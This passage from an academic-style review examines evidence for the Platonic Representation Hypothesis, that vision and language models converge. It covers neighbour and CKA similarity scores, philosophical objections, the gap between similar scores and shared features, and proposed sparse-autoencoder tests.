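The three neighbour scores are about what we would expect if the lengths differed by roughly 17% on average, with small differences common and large ones rare. At τ = 0.01 the formula requires agreement to within about 1%, which even two vision models might fail to reach. The low scores in the last row are therefore weak evidence of different geometry. The link between alignment and model size also weakened at both scales as the requirement became stricter, which is stronger evidence. This weakening agrees with the result for narrow-kernel CKA in the calibrated re-analysis.

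### Whether convergence has to be Platonic

Two philosophical papers from 2026 accept much of the mathematics but dispute its interpretation. *Reality and Practice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, accepts the observations of convergence and the use of kernels. It objects that kernels only describe relations between inputs and that the co-occurrence argument ends at a statistic of the data, so the formalism doesn't require an ideal reality behind either. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it proposes that vision and language agree because human practice connects them. In this account, categories are useful groupings held together by family resemblance, and the shared geometry reflects a changing practice at one moment.

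Models might converge because of shared human practice or because of a single underlying reality. These explanations are closer than they sound, since Huh and colleagues allow in a footnote that the joint distribution of observations could itself be the Platonic reality, with no further world state behind it. They still make different predictions. If human practice explains the convergence, models trained on data from different periods or cultures should converge to somewhat different geometries, whereas a single underlying reality should lead them toward similar ones. Comparing image and text models that both learned from today's internet cannot distinguish these possibilities.

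*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy of mind, an objection that bears more directly on shared features. Suppose a state occurs in the presence of dogs, but also when a fox appears at night. Correlations alone cannot determine whether the state represents dogs or the wider category of dogs and foxes at night. Methods based on covariance, including the similarity scores used to support the Platonic hypothesis, therefore cannot establish what a representation is about. Calibration removes chance correlations but does not solve this problem. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need an analysis based on tasks.

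### What follows about shared features

None of the results above shows that image and text models share features. Rotating one network's activations changes none of these scores, including neighbour overlap, so they do not show whether individual neurons match. Unlike a CKA of 1, a perfect neighbour score does not guarantee shared directions, because it does not measure how groups of inputs are arranged.

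Two networks can have a perfect neighbour score even when a linear readout can find the feature "animal" in only one of them. In the earlier example, two classifiers place four classes around a circle, and classifier B swaps the positions of dog and car. If the images within each class have the same small variations in both classifiers, and each class has more than k images, every image has the same k nearest neighbours in both, so the neighbour score is 1. Their CKA is only about 0.50. A straight line separates animals from vehicles in A, but no line does so in B, because cat and dog are on opposite sides of the circle with car and truck between them.

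Networks can also agree on which inputs are neighbours while relying on different properties, as in the mimic effect that Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated. This is harder to rule out between image and text models because they never process the same input. A vision model might group pictures of football matches by their green pitches, while a language model groups the captions by the word "football". Their groupings would differ only on cases such as golf courses and indoor football.

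Huh and colleagues mostly stay within these limits when they describe their own results. They claim that kernels are becoming more similar, and they warn that two models cannot converge to the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. When they mention shared features, they rely on separate evidence. They cite Dravid and colleagues' "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. These neurons are evidence that vision models share features with each other, but not with language models. Huh and colleagues also cite research in which a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough for captioning images and answering questions about them. This is better evidence that the vision model's information is linearly available than a similarity score is, but a map trained on a task can also learn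 part of the translation itself.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that if the hypothesis is true, language models would achieve some visual grounding without training on images, and larger models might produce fewer false statements. The similarity scores do not test either prediction.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey of the evidence of similarity. They suggest that models which converge "may approximate modality-agnostic abstractions", meaning concepts that do not depend on whether the input is an image or a text. According to Koepke and colleagues, proponents of training on language alone have taken the hypothesis as support for their approach. An overlap of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, mostly at the level of broad categories, justifies neither conclusion. A language model could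 group captions about sunsets together without representing anything about how a sunset looks.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalises the Platonic hypothesis as a claim that networks recover the same hidden variables up to some transformation. Dictionary-learning methods also assume that those variables are sparse, so someone could accept the Platonic hypothesis but reject the claim that networks share sparse features. Matching separately trained dictionaries on image–caption pairs would test the claim about sparse features for an image model and a text model. Pairs that separate topic from appearance, such as golf courses and indoor football, would show whether matched dictionary elements respond to the same property.

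### Whether larger models only compress their features less

Similarity scores could also rise with model size without the networks' features becoming more alike. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models score higher because they compress their features into their neurons less. Their formula gives the expected CKA between networks that encode the same features in independent random mixtures. With 10,000 features, it is 0.09 for networks with 1,024 neurons and 0.29 for networks with 4,096, even though the networks share all their features in both cases.

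This explanation fits the raw scores, but the calibrated results provide little support for it. Calibration does not remove the effect of compression, so calibrated CKA should still rise clearly with size, but most of its trend disappeared. One possible reason is that larger models also represent more features. If the numbers of features and neurons both quadruple, to 40,000 and 4,096, the expected CKA stays at 0.09. Another is that real networks do not mix their features independently, as the model assumes.

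The trend that remained after calibration is in the neighbour score, which the formula does not cover. Liu and colleagues suggest that compression distorts global distances but preserves local neighbourhoods, though they leave a formal analysis to future work. Their suggestion is plausible if the inputs form well-separated groups, because moderate distortion then cannot make a distant input look like a near one. It can still change the order of inputs that are almost equally far away. Compression would therefore mostly preserve coarse neighbourhoods and damage fine ones, which resembles the pattern that Koepke and colleagues found between images and text. But two models of the same type kept much of their fine agreement, so compression can explain the pattern only if models of the same type also arrange their features in similar ways.

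Comparing the features that sparse autoencoders recover, instead of activations, would help to decide between the explanations. The comparison would use the match rate between two models' autoencoders, relative to the rate for two autoencoders trained on the same model. If larger models score higher only because they compress less, this relative rate should be about the same for small and large models. If it rises with size, larger models share more features.
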